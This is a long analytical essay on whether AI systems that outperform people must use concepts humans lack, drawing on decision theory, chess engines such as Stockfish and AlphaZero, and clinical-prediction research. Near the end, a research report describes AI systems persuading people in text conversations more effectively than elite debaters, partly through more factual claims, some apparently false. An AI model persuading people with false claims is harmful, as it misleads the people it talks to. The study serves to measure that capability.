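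When an interviewer asked why systems wouldn't go past human features to better ones, Shah said he thought they eventually would. He would be surprised if they did so quickly, and he had in mind systems about ten times as intelligent as people, though he called that a terrible way to put it. He also admitted that part of his view was raw intuition. So Olah and Shah agree about what happens as systems approach human level, and differ mainly over how soon afterwards systems come to rely mostly on strange concepts.

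Critics of this prediction replied that it ranks concepts on a single line from worse to better, with human concepts at a point that every improving system must pass. Concepts can differ in many ways, so a system could reach human performance with concepts that are different from ours but just as useful. One critic proposed testing this with image classifiers that fall short of adults. If there were a single line, they should make the kinds of mistakes that small children make, rather than being better than children in some respects and worse in others. The same critic pointed out that a system could have some concepts cruder than ours, some like ours and some beyond them, and would then be hard to understand even if many of its concepts were familiar.

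Defenders of Shah's prediction answered that the world limits which concepts are useful. Trees are a recurring pattern that any observer on Earth would find useful, and a system that has to deal with people will need something like the concept of betrayal. The strength of that answer depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. The critics do establish that getting better does not by itself require a system to acquire human concepts along the way.

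A system may also have both human concepts and concepts that humans lack. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post, argues that a model that predicts people's behaviour needs to know how they identify trees, including which fake trees would fool them. The model may use quite different concepts to predict what will happen to the tree itself, and the post predicts that these will move further from ours as systems become more capable. If so, researchers could find every human concept inside a superhuman system without finding the concepts that explain its success.

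### The argument in full

The argument from performance seems to offer a way to settle the matter without looking inside the system at all. Written out with all its premises, it goes like this:

1. People in a field have a fixed set of concepts.
2. They make their decisions using only those concepts.
3. For any fixed set of concepts, there is a best possible performance that no rule using only those concepts can exceed.
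4. The best people already perform at that level.
5. A machine performs better than the best people.
6. Therefore the machine uses at least one distinction outside the set.

It is a mathematical fact that a given set of distinctions limits how well anyone can perform using it. The argument also assumes that human experts have already reached the limit of theirs, which people who make it rarely mention, but the conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption. Expecting concepts to become increasingly alien requires a further assumption, that a growing lead over people must come from more and more distinctions they lack.

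### The concept ceiling

Let $x$ be a situation, including the facts that determine which action would turn out best. Let $c(x)$ be its description in human concepts, and let $u(a,x)$ measure how well action $a$ turns out. A rule that sees only $c(x)$ has to treat two situations with the same description alike, however much they differ in other ways. The most it can do is find, for each description, the action with the best average result across all the situations that fit it. The average of those best results is the concept ceiling:

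$$K(c) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,x) \mid c(x)\big]\Big]$$

The proof is short. Suppose a rule $\pi$ chooses the action $\pi(c(x))$. Its average result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi(c(x)),x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[u(\pi(c(x)),x) \mid c(x)\big]\Big] \le K(c)$$

because, for each description, the action it chooses cannot do better on average than the best available action. Choosing at random doesn't help either, since a mixture of actions has an average result no higher than the best of them.

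Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call this quantity the rational agent benchmark and use the term "signals" instead of concepts. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. The doctor scores 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for a biopsy of a healthy patient and 0.5 for no biopsy, so a biopsy is worth ordering when the chance of disease is above 50%. From hospital records and chest X-rays, the researchers estimated that ideal use of the information would raise the average score by about 0.12, or roughly a quarter, over the best policy that treats every patient the same.

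They also used a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell to prove that nothing computed from a signal can raise the benchmark. A machine that only reweights or combines the human concepts in $c(x)$ therefore cannot exceed it, however elaborate the combination. A machine that does exceed it must be using something that no combination of those concepts can express, but one that falls below it might still be using a combination so long that nobody could learn it.

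The ceiling depends on what $c(x)$ includes. If it includes the position of every chess piece, the ceiling is perfect play, because any definition in terms of the 64 squares is then available. Guo, Ustun and Hullman ran into a statistical version of this problem. When descriptions are so detailed that no two patients share one, each description has a single known outcome, and the data appear to show that perfect decisions are possible. They avoided this by grouping similar cases.

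### An example with two groups

Suppose doctors can sort patients into two equally common groups and know nothing else about them. In the first group 80% have a disease, and in the second 30% do. The best rule is to call everyone in the first group ill and everyone in the second healthy. It is right 80% of the time in the first group and 70% in the second, so the highest overall accuracy doctors can expect is 75%.

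Now suppose that the doctors know this rule but slip at random one time in five and give the opposite answer. They are right in 75% of the cases where they follow the rule and in 25% of the cases where they slip:

$$0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$$

A machine that scores 72% comfortably beats the doctors, but it doesn't need a new distinction to do so. It could follow their own rule and misapply it only 6% of the time.

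A machine that scores 80% does need a distinction that doctors lack. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in the second group have some marker that doctors have never noticed, and that 150 of those 200 are ill. The machine classifies these 200 as ill and the other 800 as healthy. It is right about 150 of the 200 and 650 of the 800, which raises its accuracy in that group from 70% to 80%, and its overall accuracy to 80%.

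*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) provides a scale that makes these scores easier to compare. The scale measures how much of the possible improvement over a naive rule a theory achieves, given a fixed set of features. Here the naive rule is to call everyone ill, which is right 55% of the time.

| Decision-maker | Accuracy | Share of the possible improvement |
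|---|---|---|
| Calls everyone ill | 55% | 0% |
| Doctors who slip one time in five | 65% | 50% |
| Machine that slips 6% of the time | 72% | 85% |
| Best rule using the two groups | 75% | 100% |
| Machine that also uses the marker | 80% | 125% |

Only a result above 100% proves that the machine uses something beyond the two groups. A lower result doesn't rule that out, because a machine that used the marker but made mistakes about 13% of the time would also score 72%.

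### How far people fall short

People fall short of what familiar concepts allow. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, asked 421 people to guess house prices from six features. They disguised two features by giving them meaningless names and rescaling their values, and left the other four, such as the year of construction and the living area, easy to read. They trained one model on all six features, with some noise added, and another on the four readable ones. The two were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. Readers couldn't tell from these errors alone which model used features that people couldn't interpret.

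The researchers also calculated how much people's guesses could improve if ideally combined with each model's predictions. The model with the disguised features could reduce the squared error more, but the other model, which used only features that the participants could see and understand, could still achieve more than half that reduction. The participants were not property experts, whose guesses would presumably have left less room for improvement.

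The same researchers analysed judgements from 5,524 people who had tried to tell genuine videos from deepfakes, which are videos that AI has altered or generated. People's judgements carried about 15% of the available information value, and an AI model's predictions carried about 65%. People had also labelled the videos for seven simple features, including whether a face flickered. Information about flickering would have improved the human judgements more than the model's predictions, so people were neglecting a clue that anyone can describe. However, the total information value includes the model's own predictions as well as human concepts, so the 65% figure can't show whether the model went beyond those concepts.

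Experts often contradict their own earlier judgements too, and any such inconsistency leaves a machine some room to win by being steadier.

The ceiling is also unrealistically high for people because it assumes unlimited computing. On that assumption, anyone who sees a chess position knows whether White can force a win. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute. By this measure, computation can create usable information, which is impossible under the standard definition. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a similar idea for what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A machine can therefore far outperform people just by working out what familiar facts imply, without coming near the ceiling.

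### Whether the vocabulary is fixed

Machines sometimes change people's concepts. Schut and colleagues, for example, taught chess grandmasters some of AlphaZero's concepts. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaGo and AlphaZero, whose discoveries have given players new intuitions, with DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, whose discoveries have not yet done the same for scientists. That may mean AlphaFold's distinctions are hard to learn, or only that nobody has found a way to teach them.

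Changes in play don't always involve new concepts. Filan noted that Go players had revised their views about which corner sequences favour which side after seeing what programs played. The players already knew what a corner sequence was and changed only their opinion of particular ones. He knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking inside the programs.

Kim and colleagues suggest a stricter test of whether someone has learned a machine's concept, which is to have her predict how the machine will apply it to new cases. If experts can do this, the concept belongs in $c(x)$ from then on, and the ceiling rises. The argument can allow for such changes by specifying a date. But a machine above the ceiling one year may be below it a few years later without having changed, which weakens any prediction that the gap in concepts must keep growing.

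### Whether people use only what they can state

People make some decisions using concepts they can't state, as Polanyi's example of recognising a face shows. Yudkowsky agrees, writing that "words only trace our real thoughts", and concludes that nobody can build a powerful system purely by imitating human text. A researcher who leaves these concepts out of the argument from performance will underestimate how well a system can perform using only human concepts.

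In the medical example, suppose that experienced doctors respond to the marker without being able to say what they noticed. If they slip in using it one time in five, they score 68%. A researcher who asks them for their rule hears only about the two groups and puts the ceiling at 75%. When a machine scores 80%, she concludes that it has a concept the doctors lack. But the doctors have the same concept and use it less reliably.

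Guo, Wu and colleagues tested five image models on predicting the results of two blood tests from chest X-rays. All five provided information that was missing from radiologists' written reports. But the reports were not written to predict blood test results, and they contain only what the radiologists chose to include. The models may have used something radiologists cannot see, or something they see but don't write about. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment in which radiologists make the same predictions from the images themselves.

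### Whether the room below the ceiling runs out

If a machine keeps improving at one task while people's concepts stay the same, it must eventually exhaust what it can gain from using those concepts better. This is the most persuasive reason to expect a shift towards new concepts, and it fits Sutton's history, in which programs built on human knowledge reached a plateau. But those programs contained only what their programmers could write down, and they ran on the computers of their day, so they may have stopped well short of the best performance human concepts allow.

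The room for improvement using familiar features varies widely. Fudenberg and colleagues measured how well economic theories predict human behaviour. The best theory they tested of how people try to produce random sequences achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, while a leading theory of how people value gambles achieved 95%. They advise researchers in the first position to look for better rules that use the same features, and those in the second to look for new features. These figures are about theories, not experts, but they show that two fields with the same kind of data can differ in whether they need better rules or new features.

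Rising scores don't show how much room remains for better use of familiar concepts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats each new generation of AI on a fixed test as a source of more valuable information about the right answer. That is reasonable, but the information could become more valuable because the system has found a new distinction or because it applies the old ones better. Developers also move on to harder tasks. People probably fall further short of what familiar concepts allow when a task involves thousands of considerations than when it involves five, so each move may create new room for improvement without new concepts.

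On some tasks, a machine can't pass the ceiling however much it improves. If human concepts already capture everything in its inputs that is relevant to the outcome, the rest is chance.

### A version that works

The argument becomes sound if a measured ceiling replaces the assumption that experts have reached it:

1. On a given date, the people in a field have a set of concepts $c$, including any unstated ones that their judgements show they use.
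2. No rule that sees the machine's inputs only through $c$ can score above $K(c)$.
3. The machine reliably scores above $K(c)$.
4. Therefore it uses at least one distinction that people in the field lacked on that date.

The description must cover all the machine's inputs, including any that people never saw. Otherwise a machine with access to an extra blood test would seem to have a new concept when it only had more information. The word "reliably" is needed because a machine can score well by chance. In a trial of 100 patients, a machine whose true accuracy is 75% will score 80% or more about one time in seven.

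The ceiling is hard to measure. With few descriptions and plenty of data, one can look up which action worked best for each. Fudenberg and colleagues could do this for random sequences because there were only 128 possible descriptions, but twenty yes-or-no concepts already give more than a million. The alternative is to train a model that uses only human concepts, as researchers do with concept bottleneck models. Such a model may miss patterns, so its score is only a lower bound on the ceiling, and a machine that beats that score may not have beaten the ceiling.

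Another test works even when the machine scores below the ceiling. A researcher can collect cases that have the same description in human concepts and check whether the machine's answers differ. Random slips would also produce differences, but these wouldn't match the outcomes. In the example, only 30% of the second group are ill, but when the machine labels someone in that group ill, it is right 75% of the time, so it must be responding to something besides the group. A researcher could detect this even if the machine slipped so often that its overall score was only 72%.

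Even a successful proof of a new distinction would not establish the new-concept view, because that view is about where most of the advantage comes from. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) gives a formula for what an extra signal adds to information that is already available. For a new concept $n$, it becomes

$$\text{gain from } n = K(c, n) - K(c)$$

where $K(c,n)$ is the ceiling with the new concept included. In the example, the marker adds 80 − 75 = 5 points. The machine's lead over the doctors is 15 points, and the doctors could have gained the other 10 by following their own rule without slipping. The machine has a concept that no doctor has, but two-thirds of its lead would be available without it. If the doctors never slipped, the whole of the remaining lead would come from the marker.

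## Speed and search with familiar concepts

Programmers can do a rough version of this subtraction with real chess engines (programs that play chess). An engine has one part that judges positions and another that looks ahead. Programmers can replace or switch off either part and measure how much strength the engine gains or loses.

### How search makes up for a crude evaluation

The part that judges positions, called the evaluation function, takes a single position and returns a number. A very simple one counts material, giving 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, then subtracting the opponent's total. It ignores everything else, including which pieces are about to be captured.

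The search applies this function to future positions. It tries every legal move, every reply, every answer to each reply and so on to a chosen depth, and evaluates the positions at the end. Then it works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for that player. Let $e(s)$ be the evaluation of position $s$ from the viewpoint of the player whose turn it is, and let $s_a$ be the position after move $a$. The value of $s$ at depth $d$ is

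$$V_0(s) = e(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \max_a \big[-V_{d-1}(s_a)\big]$$

The minus sign is there because a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other.

Suppose material is level and White's queen can take a knight that a pawn protects. The capture puts White 3 points ahead, so an engine that looks one move ahead will make it. An engine that also examines Black's replies finds that the pawn can take the queen, leaving White 6 points behind, so it chooses a quiet move that keeps material level. The search works out the effect of protection from the rules, even though the evaluation function contains no such concept.

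In a fork, a knight might attack Black's king and a rook at once. The material count doesn't change until Black has dealt with the check and the knight takes the rook. An engine that looks far enough ahead to see the capture will play and avoid forks without any concept of a fork. Many tactical ideas in chess manuals are shortcuts for players who cannot calculate all the consequences, and a fast enough machine can do without them.

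Engines save time with a method called alpha-beta search. Once the engine has calculated that the quiet move keeps material level, it can reject the capture as soon as it finds one reply that wins the queen, without examining Black's other replies. With 30 legal moves a turn, two moves by each side produce 810,000 positions. If the engine tries the best moves first, alpha-beta search evaluates only 1,799 of them and chooses the same move as a full search.

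In a subtle evaluation of a few positions, one overlooked capture can easily matter more than everything the evaluation got right. Search instead misses anything whose effects appear only beyond the depth it reaches, such as a weak pawn that may lose a player the game forty moves later. Strong engines have therefore always needed an evaluation that covers more than material.

### Deep Blue and Stockfish

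Deep Blue's designers tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, and they added others to cover known weaknesses of computers. The machine had 480 purpose-built chips, and Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that each searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. He describes speed as secondary but still important. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the whole machine at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov at two. Deep Blue won the 1997 match by only one point over six games, so it was about as strong as the best human rather than far stronger, and it reached that level with concepts from books that were also available to Kasparov.

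Engines with human-designed evaluations widened the gap over the following decade, according to *PAWN* (2026). The best known is Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers. Its "classical" evaluation combined many chess concepts that experts had coded by hand. The volunteers tuned it with Fishtest, which tests proposed changes over thousands of games.

In August 2020 they added a second evaluation, a small neural network called NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"). Its inputs are basic facts such as the positions of the pieces, with none of the experts' concepts. A move changes only a few inputs, so the engine can reuse most of the previous calculation and run the network quickly on an ordinary processor. Both evaluations fed the same kind of alpha-beta search, so the change is a fairly good natural experiment.

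Estimates of how much the network strengthened Stockfish vary widely. Stockfish's announcement of the change reported a gain of about 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games and about 89 over 40,000 longer ones. Later that month, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the developers gained about 20 more points by using the network only when material was fairly balanced, and the old evaluation otherwise. Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of the project's documentation, describes the classical evaluation as about 250 points weaker, which gives the network an expected score of about 81% against it. The early tests used the first networks, and the gap grew as developers trained better ones and left the classical evaluation unchanged.

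The third figure is the loss of about 2 points when Stockfish's developers deleted the classical evaluation code in July 2023 (the documentation says August). Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. According to the developers' note, reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, the engine by then used the old evaluation only in positions that a large material advantage had nearly decided. The figure measures the effect of removing the evaluation from those positions, so it doesn't show how well Stockfish would play with that evaluation alone.

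The 250-point figure is approximate. The network roughly halves the number of positions Stockfish can examine per second, so the network version's lead would be larger if both versions examined the same number. But developers have adjusted the search to suit the network since 2020, which may disadvantage the old evaluation.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's rating on a leading engine list in April 2026 as 3,652. Subtracting the 250-point gap leaves about 3,400 for an engine with the classical evaluation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the strongest human players at roughly 3,000. On these numbers, human-written concepts and search account for about 400 points of Stockfish's 650-point lead over the strongest humans, and the network accounts for the rest.

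Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, and human ratings from games between people, so the two scales may not match. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) cites a program rated 2,895 against people online and 2,299 in an engine tournament. That 596-point difference is larger than the 400 points in question.

The order of events is better evidence than the ratings. Chess engines became superhuman with evaluations written by people, years before the network was added in 2020. The settings that Fishtest found changed how much familiar concepts counted, so they are still a better use of those concepts, even if no person would have chosen them.

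### The same network with and without search

Researchers can also keep a program's evaluation and switch off its search. AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search that the network guides. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a rating of 5,185 for the full program, with five seconds per move, and 3,055 for the network alone. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a rating of 3,739, so the network alone would have an expected score of about 2% against it.

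*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same design. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports this comparison for a newer engine with a much deeper search. In the table, "network alone" means the program plays the move its network rates most promising. Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings are on the same scale.

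| Program | Network alone | With search | Amount of search per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| Engine of 2026 (chess) | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 searches | 1,593 |

These gains show how much the programs depend on looking ahead, but they don't show that the programs' concepts are familiar, because the search still relies on the network's evaluations. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero had learned the basic ideas of human Go and also strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

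Better networks also make search more valuable. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same games and paired each with the same search. Changing the type of network added more than 600 points, and using one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions added about 600 more. Past a certain depth, more search is a poor substitute for better evaluation. In the 2026 engine, a smaller copy of the network reached 2,873 points with 100,000 searches per move, while the original network reached about 3,114 with a tenth as many. The last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points.

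AlphaGo Zero's network learned by predicting which moves the search would choose. As the network improved, it guided a better search, and the network then trained on that search's choices. Some of the network's strength when it plays without search therefore comes from earlier searches.

### Strong chess without explicit search

In chess, the best evidence that strong play doesn't come only from search is that some networks play well without it. Ruoss and colleagues took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, searching for a twentieth of a second per estimate. They then trained a large network on the resulting 15 billion estimates. The network scores every legal move and picks the highest-scoring one, without examining any replies. In fast online games against people, it reached the rating of 2,895 that Miłosz and colleagues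 cite. Almost every game leads to positions that were not in the training data, so the network cannot have reached this rating by memorising positions.

Ruoss and colleagues call this grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues think that label goes beyond the evidence, since online ratings are well above traditional tournament ratings and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. Fast games also leave people little time to look ahead, which favours a network that doesn't. Newer networks are stronger, though. The best version of the Chessformer network is rated 2,466, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss's network on the same engine scale.

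Even master-level play without search is impressive, because human masters calculate and would play much worse if they had to choose moves at a glance. The network must therefore choose better moves without calculating than a master would, although this could come from weighing familiar features more exactly. But these networks are still far weaker than engines that search, so they do not account for most of the machines' lead over people.

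Some of these networks also seem to look ahead internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network on 22,500 puzzles that it could solve but a weaker network could not. The network keeps separate internal information for each square of the board. The researchers replaced this information, one square at a time, with what the network computes for a slightly altered position, and measured how its choice of move changed.

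The square to which the player would move after the opponent's reply mattered far more than would be expected if the network considered only the current position. Replacing the network's information at that square reduced the odds of the correct move enough to lower a 50% probability to about 13%. The strongest effect from any unrelated square was less than a third as large, on a logarithmic scale. A probe could also predict that later move from the network's features with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

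Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose if its calculation stopped early. In thousands of puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move partway through but later replaced it, usually with a safer one. The researchers measured how strongly each stage favoured concepts such as king safety and threats, then adjusted the network's features to counteract its preference for safety. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions, which is good evidence that familiar concepts affect the network's choices as well as being readable from its features.

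So a program "without search" may still search to some extent inside its network. It is unclear how much, since Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that require calculation, and the network's fixed number of layers limits how far it can look ahead.

### What the 250 points consist of

Stockfish's network could have gained its 250 points without learning any new concepts. Better weighting of familiar concepts is the simplest explanation, but it probably accounts for only a small part of the gain, because volunteers had already spent years tuning the weight of each classical term.

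Interactions between familiar facts are a stronger candidate. The first networks took as inputs the square of a king combined with the type and square of each other piece, so the value of a knight could depend on exactly where the king stood. A handwritten formula can include some of these dependencies, but only as many as programmers have time to think of and test. Chess players know that a knight is worth more near the enemy king, but they could not apply thousands of exact adjustments to that rule, even though each would have a short definition.

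Part of the gain may also come from the network approximating the results of search. Stockfish's developers trained it on evaluations from a search of moderate depth, and Ruoss and colleagues note that these came from an earlier version of Stockfish that used human chess concepts. The network was therefore trained to predict the result of applying those concepts several moves ahead. If it does this well, the engine gets the benefit of extra search depth each time it evaluates a position. The network may still have formed unfamiliar features to make those predictions.

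Some familiar concepts are also hard to program, such as the fortress, a defensive position that the opponent cannot break despite having more material. Players recognise fortresses, but search handles them poorly because searching further ahead reveals no change. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an example in which a network without search finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. That network belongs to the Leela project, but Stockfish's network could have gained points in the same way, by learning concepts that players knew but programmers had not managed to program.

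The evidence for new features is harder to interpret. Monroe and colleagues extracted 8,192 features from a Chessformer network. Many matched known ideas such as forks and pins, and others lesser-known patterns. But they had trained the network to predict human moves, so we would expect its concepts to be largely human.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reach the opposite conclusion about Ruoss's searchless network. They trained probes for six human concepts, including control of the centre. The probes were up to 85% accurate in early layers but typically only 50–65% accurate in deep ones, which the researchers describe as a drift towards "alien" representations. The deep layers may instead be turning information about the position into a score for a move, and no longer need to keep the original concepts in an easily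 readable form. The results show that familiar concepts become harder to find, but they don't identify any unfamiliar concept that replaces them.

Stockfish's developers kept the classical code for three years, partly because they hoped to find useful extra inputs for the network in it, but they never did. This suggests that the network had already captured, in some form, most of what the human concepts could contribute. A more direct test would be to train an evaluation on the classical terms and short combinations of them, put it into Stockfish and measure how many of the 250 points it recovers. Any points it recovered would come from better use of familiar concepts. The rest could come from new features or from combinations too long for the test to include.

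For now, interactions and compressed search seem the most likely to explain most of the gain. Later work on concepts extracted from AlphaZero addresses more directly whether game-playing networks use concepts that human players lack.

### Persuasion at machine speed

A conversation has no fixed set of moves to search, but speed can matter there too. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a person. The AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions.

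The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them. During coaching, the debaters could see what the AI would have written at any point in their own past conversations. In a separate attempt, the researchers restricted an AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters'. The last column shows how many points less each persuader shifted opinions than the unrestricted AI did.

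| Persuader | Words per reply | Delay before reply | Shortfall against unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When it wrote at human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage is therefore unlikely to have come from a principle of persuasion the debaters lacked, since such a principle should have helped in short messages too. The AI's basic strategy was also familiar, because the researchers had instructed it to persuade people by providing information, which earlier work had found effective.

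Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restriction cut this to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell less.

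The experiment varied length and speed directly, but not the number of claims, so the evidence that the number of claims matters is mostly correlational. The debaters' results don't fit the correlation perfectly. Coaching raised their average by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies fewer than five claims per conversation afterwards. They made less than half as many claims as the restricted AI but were just as persuasive, so each of their claims may have been more persuasive.

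The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did, measured against a conversation that made no appeal. The researchers did not repeat the speed restriction in that experiment, so it is unknown whether the fundraisers would have tied with a slower AI.

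## Better weights and steadier judgement

Formulas simple enough to work out by hand were matching or beating experts before electronic computers existed. The formulas involved no search, and their speed didn't matter because the experts could take their time. In the autumn of 1939, a clerk at the University of Minnesota predicted the first-term grades of 162 new students by putting each student's high-school rank and aptitude score into a formula that researchers had fitted to an earlier class. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, made their own predictions from the same two numbers plus an interview, several more tests and an eight-page form. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the clerk's predictions correlated 0.45 with the men's grades and 0.70 with the women's, compared with 0.35 and 0.69 for the counsellors. The differences were small enough to be chance,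 but the extra information gave the counsellors no advantage.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered 16 to 20 such comparisons, depending on how strictly one judges relevance. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later judged in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the exception should have counted as a tie. Meehl was cautious about generalizing from these results. Nearly all the studies involved predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and many gave little information about how skilled their experts were.

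*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared formulas with experts across 136 studies of human health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33–47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Some of these studies show where the experts go wrong. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes one in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system. They recorded specific features of each biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival, so the doctors had noticed the useful information but combined it poorly.

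### A formula that copies the expert

The formulas in those studies learned from real outcomes, which gave them an advantage over the experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, removed that advantage by fitting formulas to the experts' own judgements. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using the patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a standard personality questionnaire. Meehl had chosen this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered far more than the individual scores, so the task should have favoured people over a simple sum.

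For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that person's ratings. He then compared the ratings and the weighted sum with the patients' actual diagnoses. The weighted sum was more accurate than the ratings for 86% of the psychologists, although Goldberg had not used the diagnoses to choose the weights. When he chose the weights using a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the weighted sum was still more accurate 72% of the time.

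An equation that psychologists call the lens model explains how a copy can beat its original:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the expert's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgements and the true outcomes.
- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues (the facts she is given) predicts the outcomes.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts her judgements. Random slips lower it, and so does any rule she follows that isn't a weighted sum.
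- $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of her weighted sum and those of the best one, so it measures how nearly right her weights are.
- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of her judgements and of the outcomes that the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she knows something valid that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling combination of cues.

A copy of the expert keeps her weights but applies them without variation, so $R_s$ becomes 1, the second term disappears, and accuracy is $G R_e$. If $R_e = 0.8$, $R_s = 0.75$, $G = 0.95$ and $C = 0$, the expert's accuracy is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.57. Her copy reaches 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and the best weights reach 0.80. Steadiness accounts for 0.19 of the 0.23 gap between the expert and the best formula, and better weights account for the other 0.04.

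The copy also loses any valid knowledge the expert has outside the weighted sum. With $C = 0.3$, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.66, or about 0.12, which raises her accuracy to 0.69. She would need a $C$ of about 0.48 to match her copy. Only accuracy above 0.80 requires new cues or combinations that a weighted sum leaves out. This concept ceiling applies only to weighted sums, and it may be higher if the same cues can be combined in any way.

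In Goldberg's data, by contrast, better weighting was worth about twice as much as steadier judgement. For the typical psychologist, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77, $G$ 0.68 and $C$ 0.08. Copying her added about 0.07 by removing unsteadiness but lost about 0.05 by discarding valid judgement, so accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.31. The best weights raised it by a further 0.15, to 0.46. Finding those weights required diagnoses from hundreds of patients. The weights were new knowledge but not a new concept, since every psychologist in the study knew all 11 scores.

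Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised accuracy to 0.35. This beat the typical copy, and a copy of the average was no more accurate, presumably because averaging had cancelled most of the random error. The most accurate individual reached 0.39. A formula that adds three of the scores and subtracts two others reached 0.44, higher than any psychologist or the panel's average. A club player could do that sum in her head, and it uses fewer than half the concepts the psychologists had.

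### Equal and random weights

If Goldberg's copies worked because they applied the experts' sound weights more steadily, those weights should beat weights picked at random. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan checked this in five studies. They put the cues on a common scale and kept only whether each one raised or lowered the prediction (higher test scores predict better grades, for instance). They drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times per study, and also tried equal weights. The table shows correlations with the true outcome. The last column is for weights fitted to some of the cases and tested on others.

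| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
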